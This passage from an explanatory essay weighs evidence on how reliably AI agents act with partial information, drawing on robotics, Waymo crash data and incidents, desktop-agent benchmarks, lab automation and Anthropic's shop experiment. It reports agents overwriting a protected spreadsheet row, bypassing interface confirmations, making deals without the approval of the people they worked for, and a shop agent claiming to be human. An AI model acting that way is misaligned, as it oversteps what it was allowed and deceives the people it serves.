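| Tidying, making beds, folding towels | Helix 2.5, 56% for the whole job | Partly |
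| New short tasks built from familiar movements | π0.7, 60–80%; GEN-1.5, 59–83% | Partly |
| Precise insertion | Up to 99% with particular parts | Hardly anyone has shown it |
| Cooking a meal, assembling furniture | Pieces of the task only | Unknown, since no robot does the whole task |

Herd's phrase therefore fits the first three rows in 2026, though it was premature for most of them when he wrote it. Performance in the middle rows is improving fast. Precise insertion is further behind because what a policy learns from one plug or lock usually helps little with another.

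The middle rows of the table matter most for the mug task. The robot has to open an unfamiliar cupboard, move a bowl and grasp a mug. If each step works 70% of the time, as π0.7's results on new tasks suggest, all three will work about 34% of the time. At Memo's level of reliability, all three would work 97% of the time. An agent that notices a failed step and tries again can make up much of the difference, provided the failure hasn't broken the bowl.

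## How reliable must action be? The evidence from self-driving cars

A robot fetching a mug can usually recover from a failed step if it notices the failure and nothing has broken. JoeTheUser thought that most actions in the world leave less room for error. In the first of the two comments, JoeTheUser contrasted ChatGPT, which might answer complex questions correctly 80% of the time, with a self-driving car, which must get simpler-looking judgments right at least 99.9% of the time and needs good fallbacks for the rest. In 2023, few driverless cars were on the road to test this claim. Waymo alone now provides more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

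### What a second try is worth

Suppose a job takes 50 steps and each succeeds with probability 0.95. If one failure ruins the job, the agent will finish it only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the time. Now suppose the agent notices 90% of its failures and retries each of those once. A step succeeds if the first try works, or if the first try fails, the agent notices, and the second try works:

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.993

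The whole job now succeeds about 70% of the time, nine times as often as before, even though none of the parts has improved. This is the best quantitative support for Seth Herd's view that error-checking can make up for unreliable parts. But the result depends on some generous assumptions and is very sensitive to them.

| What happens after a failed step | Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
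|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 8% |
| The agent notices 90% of failures but can undo only half of those | 97.1% | 23% |
| The agent notices half of its failures and retries once | 97.4% | 26% |
| The agent notices 90% and retries once | 99.3% | 70% |
| The agent notices 90% and retries as often as it likes | 99.5% | 77% |
| The agent notices every failure and retries once | 99.75% | 88% |

Unlimited retries add only seven percentage points, because the agent doesn't retry when it misses a failure. Detecting the last 10% of failures would help more than any number of retries. These figures hold only if a second try is as likely to work as the first. That's a reasonable assumption if a gripper slipped by chance, but not if the cause of the failure remains, as when the robot dog's detector couldn't pick out a green ball on green grass.

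Drivers can't retry a collision, but they can be safe without nearly perfect judgment because most of their mistakes don't cause one. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one every 10,600 hours. A driver who makes one judgment a second and gets 99.9% of them right would make 3.6 mistakes an hour, or about 38,000 for every injury crash. One judgment a second is only a guess, but the estimate shows that nearly all of a driver's mistakes must be harmless or corrected in time. Being right 99.9% of the time wouldn't be enough without fallbacks, which provide most of the safety.

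### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo began as Google's self-driving project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes this comparison with people:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
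|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and include crashes no matter who caused them. The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Scanlon and colleagues worked out the method in a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2024). Waymo adjusts the rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

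That last correction favors Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. Chance isn't a good explanation either. The cars had about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Even if their true average were 9, about the highest a 95% confidence interval allows, the reduction would be roughly 85%.

Waymo did this analysis itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city. The crash rate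 was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

These results are strong, but they measure injuries, not judgment. The average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A self-driving car has none of these problems, so it could judge situations somewhat worse than an alert person and still crash less. The human rates also leave out freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may be weak evidence about the current system.

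The breakdown by crash type is better evidence about the cars' judgment. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. Avoiding these crashes often means anticipating what somebody else will do, as in JoeTheUser's example of the child and ball. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the human rate, probably because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

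The service has also spread well beyond the five areas in the safety data. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports 15 US cities. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports 13 operating areas, some covering several cities.

### How much help the cars get

A driverless car may still have a person helping it remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often this happens. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

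Most of these helpers can't drive the vehicle. According to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, people who support Aurora's driverless trucks can offer context, such as details about an unusual road closure, but can't steer or brake. Tesla's staff, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo's reply to the senator says that its car sends a question and keeps driving while it waits. A person might tell it what an object is or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject the suggestion. Answers take seconds on average, and the company says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anybody answers.

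Waymo's staffing limits how much remote help its cars can receive. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars that provided over 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which is at most 1 minute 46 seconds per ride, or per ten miles of driving. The true figure must be lower because the same people also check whether cars are clean and deal with the police after crashes.

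Human helpers are not secretly driving the cars, but the time they spend helping is a poor measure of how much their help matters. A two-second answer may decide whether a car gets past a fallen tree or blocks the street for an hour. The crash record reflects the cars and their helpers working together, and no published data shows what it would be without the helpers.

### When the traffic lights went out

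On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. The cars' sensors don't seem to have been the problem, and the software already had a rule for dark signals, which it treats as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

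The trouble came from a precaution that had worked in smaller power cuts. At some dark signals, a car would send a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. This time many cars sent requests at once, and the requests piled up. If 70 people each need 30 seconds to answer, they can clear 140 requests a minute, which is plenty on an ordinary day. But if 500 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits about three and a half minutes in a traffic jam.

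The retry arithmetic assumes failures are independent, but one power cut affected every car in the area. It also weakened the fallback because mobile networks failed too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The stopped cars then got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, notes that freeing one car may require moving another first, which is hard for a system that handles each car separately.

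Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the cars' perception, though the decision to ask so often was part of the software's design. The company paused its service during the power cut and told the cars to pull over. Afterwards it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

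The new information should help with the next power cut, but not necessarily with other emergencies. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. In April 2026 California adopted rules that let local emergency officials declare an area off limits. Driverless cars already inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News, and the rules also set standards for remote staff. Officials can therefore supply some of the judgment that the cars lack, as long as they can still communicate with the cars.

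### School buses

A stopped school bus with flashing red lights is a much more ordinary situation, and the law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then continue. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed the cars now did better than people in this situation. The Austin school district reported five more violations that month. In December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars, which meant a software update.

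The violations continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began investigating them. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January 2026. In clear daylight, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No one was hurt.

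Here the car's first reaction was correct, but it fell back on a human supervisor and followed bad advice that it was able to reject, which made the outcome worse. The language models that overrode a good motor policy posed the same risk, except that the mistaken supervisor there was a model rather than a person.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, so it would be unfair to conclude that people are better at this. But the case supports JoeTheUser's remark about simple-looking judgments more than the power cut does, because the bus was ordinary, the car had evidently identified it as a possible school bus, and two rounds of software changes had not made the behaviour reliable. By late January Austin had recorded 23 violations, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May, according to Education Week (2026).

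### Road works on the freeway

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to fix the problem, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

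Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering places with workers and equipment. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. The company says the November incidents near the construction site caused no collisions or injuries.

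The public accounts don't establish whether the cars failed to detect the cones and signs or detected them but misinterpreted them. The patrol incident looks more like misinterpretation, since police cars holding back traffic are large and have flashing lights. A person who has never seen such a traffic break can usually guess that the police don't want to be overtaken, which is the kind of ad-hoc action JoeTheUser described.

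The three cars that entered the same closure also show how a fleet differs from human drivers. If one person misreads a closure, the next may read it correctly, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat the mistake until someone fixes it. A fix that works, however, reaches the whole fleet at once.

A large fleet also meets rare events often. Something that happens once every million miles would come up about once in 77 years for a person who drives 13,000 miles a year, but about four times a week for a fleet that drives four million miles a week. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep running into situations they are not prepared for. One would expect this as the fleet grows, even if the cars were getting no worse.

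### Slowing, stopping and asking

Driverless cars have several stages for dealing with situations they don't understand. They first stay within limits that make understanding less important. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate system in the car that checks every path the main driving software proposes and can block any that would break a traffic law or risk a collision. In ambiguous situations, the car requests advice from remote helpers while it continues to drive. If it loses contact with them, it looks for a place to pull over. Engineers call the end of this sequence a minimal risk condition.

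This is quite close to the safe zones that JoeTheUser thought people and animals were good at. Engineers have built much of this ability into machines without anything like a complete model of the world, which is evidence against the suggestion that such a model may be necessary.

The incidents reveal two weaknesses. One is that stopping does more harm when many cars do it at once. A single stopped car causes a delay of a few minutes, but hundreds stopped during a disaster can block ambulances and fire engines. A car can't detect this from its own cameras, so it needs information about the rest of the fleet and the city.

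The other weakness is that asking and stopping work only if the car detects that something is wrong. The cars at the dark signals detected their own uncertainty, but the cars that entered the construction zone probably didn't, or they would have had good reason to stop outside it. More remote assistants would have shortened the queue in San Francisco but wouldn't help a car that never sends a question. In the retry table, adding assistants corresponds to adding attempts, while helping such a car requires noticing more failures.

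Engineers can look for unnoticed failures afterwards. Waymo uses a separate AI model, called the Critic, to search recordings of real and simulated driving for bad behaviour. Waymo also practises rare events in simulations where other traffic reacts to the car. Replaying a recording isn't enough, because a recorded driver won't brake when the simulated car swerves. Ortega and colleagues described the same limit in recordings of experts.

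### What carries over to language-model agents

Language models play a limited part in self-driving cars. Waymo uses vision-language models to help interpret complicated scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. It also uses large models to train smaller ones that run quickly in the car. But it rejects letting one network turn camera images directly into steering with nothing to check it. In 2024 its researchers did build EMMA, an experimental model based on Google's Gemini that took camera images and wrote out a path for the car. They noted that it could handle only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

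Waymo's record is evidence that machines can act reliably in a complex public setting, but its cars are not language-model agents, and the conditions behind that record are fairly demanding. The cars combine cameras and lidar with radar, which works through fog and heavy rain. They have detailed maps of each city before they carry passengers there. The company has also spent 17 years working on one kind of machine, which has a few controls and a written set of traffic laws to follow.

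The company's view that cameras alone aren't enough gives some support to people who think hardware still matters, though the company has an interest in saying so, since Tesla, its best-known rival, relies mainly on cameras. JoeTheUser was right that better sensors don't settle the question, but a sensor can be good enough for a task in principle and still make too many errors to be as reliable as the task requires. Adding a second kind of sensor helps most when the two fail for different reasons, so that fog, for example, doesn't impair both.

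A general agent in an unfamiliar kitchen would have few of these advantages. It may have no map and no team that has practised in similar rooms for years. Nobody will have updated its software after an earlier robot failed in the same situation. Engineers closed particular gaps for the cars by supplying information about power cuts and making changes for school buses, which doesn't show that the cars can close such gaps alone. The driving record therefore refutes the strong claim that machines can't act well with partial information, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a language model could do so in a place its developers hadn't prepared for.

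Mistakes also matter less in a kitchen. A robot that does 30 jobs a day at 99.9% reliability fails about once a month, and most people would accept a broken mug that often. But if one failure in a thousand hurts somebody, a million households would have 30 injuries a day, even though each household would go about 91 years between injuries on average. A regulator would probably respond much as California's did.

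## Acting through software and through people

An agent can act in the world without a robot body. It can order a mug from a shop, ask someone to look in the cupboard, or send instructions to laboratory machines. If these routes work well, the quality of robot hands matters less than it seemed, and any agent that still fails must be failing for some other reason.

### Reading a web page without seeing it

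Seth Herd had expected sensors to be easy to add, but around the end of 2024 he listed the lack of vision among three reasons why agents had advanced more slowly than he had forecast. Without vision, he said, agents couldn't read web pages well, and developers had spent a lot of time working around the failures by hand. His other two reasons were that models needed special training before step-by-step reasoning worked well, and that companies were keener on better models than on better agents.

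The third reason surprised him, because a web page is written in HTML, a text format that a language model ought to read easily. But HTML only lists what a page contains. The browser combines it with style rules and scripts to decide what appears and where. Suppose an agent has to click "Buy" while a cookie notice covers the page. The code contains the button and the notice, and perhaps a closed menu and a second layout for phones, but nothing next to the button indicates that the notice is covering it. The button may also be a picture with no label. A person looking at the screen sees at once what is on top and what is greyed out.

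A screenshot supplies that information, but the model then has to find the button in the picture and give the coordinates to click. Early models were bad at this. In 2024, Tianbao Xie and colleagues released OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks. GPT-4 completed about 12% of them from a text outline of the screen, and the version of GPT-4 with vision completed about 5% from screenshots alone. People completed 72%. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a revised version of the test, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026).

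The sensor already existed, since any computer could take a screenshot, but models had to get better at using it. They are still improving. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a control in a screenshot of professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Long jobs on a desktop

The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0 because high scores on such short tasks are weak evidence that an agent can do office work. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each.

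In one of them, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, works out the right amount from messy receipts, and matches the receipts to emails and bank charges. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. Two records also disagree in a way only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask before submitting. A second language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

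Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and a program can check most of them in the finished files and accounts. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, with some counting more than others. Epoch AI instead charts the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, which gives a very different impression.

| Model | Version of the test | Partial score | Tasks completed in full |
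|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All tasks, June 2026 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All tasks, June 2026 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline tasks, August 2026 | 65.7% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline tasks, August 2026 | 70.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline tasks, August 2026 | 72.6% | Not reported |

Astra's rate of full completion must therefore be lower than 72.6%, but how much lower can't be worked out from the partial score. If every task had 27 checkpoints and an agent passed each one independently 72.6% of the time, it would complete fewer than one task in 5,000 (0.726²⁷). To complete half the tasks, it would have to pass each checkpoint 97.5% of the time. Real agents complete far more tasks than this calculation suggests, because their successes cluster in the tasks they handle well. The last three rows cover only the tasks that work without internet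 access, so part of the rise since June may come from the change of tasks.

Agents have become much faster. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that agents took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's time is probably faster than most people's would be. Computing costs were still high in June, when the best configuration of Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per task.

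A second test grades intermediate steps. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Some of the failures Dong identified were clicks in the wrong place, so pointing is not yet fully reliable. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* listed computer use among the improvements in the company's newest models.

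### Missed messages and moving buttons

A desktop comes close to the test proposed earlier, in which a person and an agent control the same machine. Two people completed each OSWorld 2.0 task from start to finish, using the same programs as the agent, before XLANG Lab accepted it, so the screen, mouse and keyboard were sufficient for the tasks. The main difference is that a person watches the screen continuously, while the agent gets a still picture after each action or batch of actions.

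That difference explains some of the failures. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page. The agent sees the close button, but the advertisement has moved by the time the agent clicks. As with the sliding mug, the agent needs a faster loop rather than better judgment. People deal with such things without thinking, which may be why only 11% of the tasks that people could finish within half an hour were also easy for the models.

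Most of the failures that XLANG Lab describes had other causes. In a purchase-order task, colleagues change the rules, the budget and the permitted suppliers while the agent is working, through chat messages that it can read. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. Agents also lost track of instructions they had read hours earlier, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes, although Herd's argument depends on error-checking.

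In another case, an additional sensor would not have helped, because the agent already had the information it needed and did not use it. It found that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, and the disk filled up.

Software can also give an agent more information than a person would have at the same screen. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went around the visible interface in about a third of their tasks, and in about 14% they extracted data hidden in the program. Bypassing the interface sometimes saves time, but it can also skip a warning or confirmation that the designers deliberately included.

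These results support the ad-hoc view better than most of the robot experiments do, because a lack of hands can't explain them. They don't show a permanent limit. The failures described in detail come from models that newer ones were already overtaking by September, and only ten of the tasks change while the agent is working. OpenAI says Astra is better than earlier models at taking in new requirements without losing track of the original request, which the purchase-order task needs.

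### From a pipetting robot to an automated laboratory

Laboratory machines are actuators too, and language models have operated them since 2023. Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described an early example, Coscientist, in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. They connected GPT-4 to web search, a tool for running code, the equipment's documentation and a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between containers.

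The researchers asked the GPT-4 system to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up suitable conditions, chose from the chemicals available, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program used the wrong name for a command to the heating and shaking unit, so the system consulted the manual, corrected the program and ran it. Chemical analysis found both intended products. People still moved the sample plates between instruments by hand, but they didn't make the decisions.

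Another Coscientist experiment was closer to the problem of the hidden mug. GPT-4 had to work out which coloured liquids were on a plate that it couldn't see. It requested a measurement of how much light each sample absorbed at different wavelengths, and wrote a program to interpret the numbers. The measurements contained enough information to identify the liquids, but GPT-4 got the right answer only after a prompt told it to think about how colours absorb light.

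By February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had connected GPT-5 to a much more automated laboratory. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply with a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. The many ingredients in such a mixture affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict. GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, software checked that the laboratory could carry them out, and robotic equipment mixed them, incubated them and measured the protein. The model then analysed the results and designed the next batch.

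Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best recipe cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the previous best published result and raised the yield by 27%. People prepared the chemicals and supplies, loaded and unloaded the machines, and helped improve the procedures, but they no longer had to carry each plate from one instrument to the next.

This is a substantial result from a closed loop in the physical world, but the setting suited the model unusually well. The test protein glows, so a machine can measure how much there is. A failed mixture costs little and doesn't spoil the next one, and the model can take several minutes to think without causing problems. It is also unclear how much the model's judgment contributed, because an ordinary optimisation program might have done well with 36,000 attempts.

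Even here, the model has only partial information. A low reading may mean that the recipe is bad, that a nozzle was blocked or that an ingredient had spoiled. Repeating a mixture elsewhere on the plate can reveal a blocked nozzle, but not a spoiled ingredient that went into every sample. A technician might notice that a bottle looked cloudy, but the model won't learn about it unless an instrument measures cloudiness or somebody reports it.

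### Claude's shop

For Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs (the company behind the butter-delivery test) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work of stocking the shop.

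The first version of the agent lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which describes the second phase, reports that staff talked the first version into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic then upgraded the model to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools. The business began to make money and expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

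Some of the improvement came from better information. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss, much as a compass reading made models better at steering a robot dog. A browser let Claudius check suppliers' prices and delivery times. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making Claudius look these up before answering a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

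Adding a supervisor helped much less. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so its checks added less than we would expect from the retry arithmetic.

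Three incidents show why it is worth separating access from judgment:

- **Shoplifting.** A member of staff reported that people were taking things without paying. Claudius couldn't see the fridge, which is a lack of access. But it then proposed to message the unidentified thieves, and offered the person who had reported them a job as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A camera might have identified the thieves but wouldn't have corrected the wage.
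- **Onions.** An engineer proposed fixing a price in January's onions. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. Both agents could have searched for the rule, but neither did.
- **The election.** During a vote on a name for the chief executive, somebody claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed it. It later announced that an employee named Mihir had become the real chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in.

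Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, because it wanted a person to check each purchase. An agent limited in this way lacks permission, and better sensors or judgment won't let it buy anything until somebody decides to trust it.

Staff tired of trying to trick the shop, so Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try. The reporters found their own ways to get free goods. In a later experiment, Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude agents bargain for its employees in a marketplace on Slack, the company's messaging system. The agents made deals without asking the employees for approval. Four versions of the market ran at once, and people exchanged the goods traded in one of them.

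### When the sensor is a person

A person can supply much of what a robot lacks. A person who is asked to restock a fridge will deal with a jammed door without further instructions, so the agent doesn't have to work out how. People can also mention possibilities the agent never considered, such as that a missing mug is in the dishwasher.

However, people have reasons of their own for what they say, and a camera doesn't. An agent that hears a claim should update its belief like this:

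odds after = odds before × P(claim | true) / P(claim | false)

Suppose Claudius thought there was a 10% chance that the whole group had voted for Big Dawg, and that the colleague would certainly say so if it were true. If the colleague would make the claim only 5% of the time when it was false, hearing it raises the probability to 69%. If the colleague enjoys playing tricks and would make the false claim 80% of the time, hearing it raises the probability only to 12%. The strength of the same claim as evidence depends on the speaker's motive, which the agent can't observe directly. Honest people also make mistakes, like the remote assistant who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

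These routes therefore get around the shortage of good robot hands, at least for work that somebody is willing to do or that a machine already does. But the agent may still lack information it needs. An office agent may not know that a message has changed its task, a laboratory agent may not know that an ingredient has spoiled, and an agent running a shop may not know who is joking. In many of these cases the agent could find out by opening the chat, running a control sample or asking for a list of the votes, but it will do so only if it suspects that something is missing.
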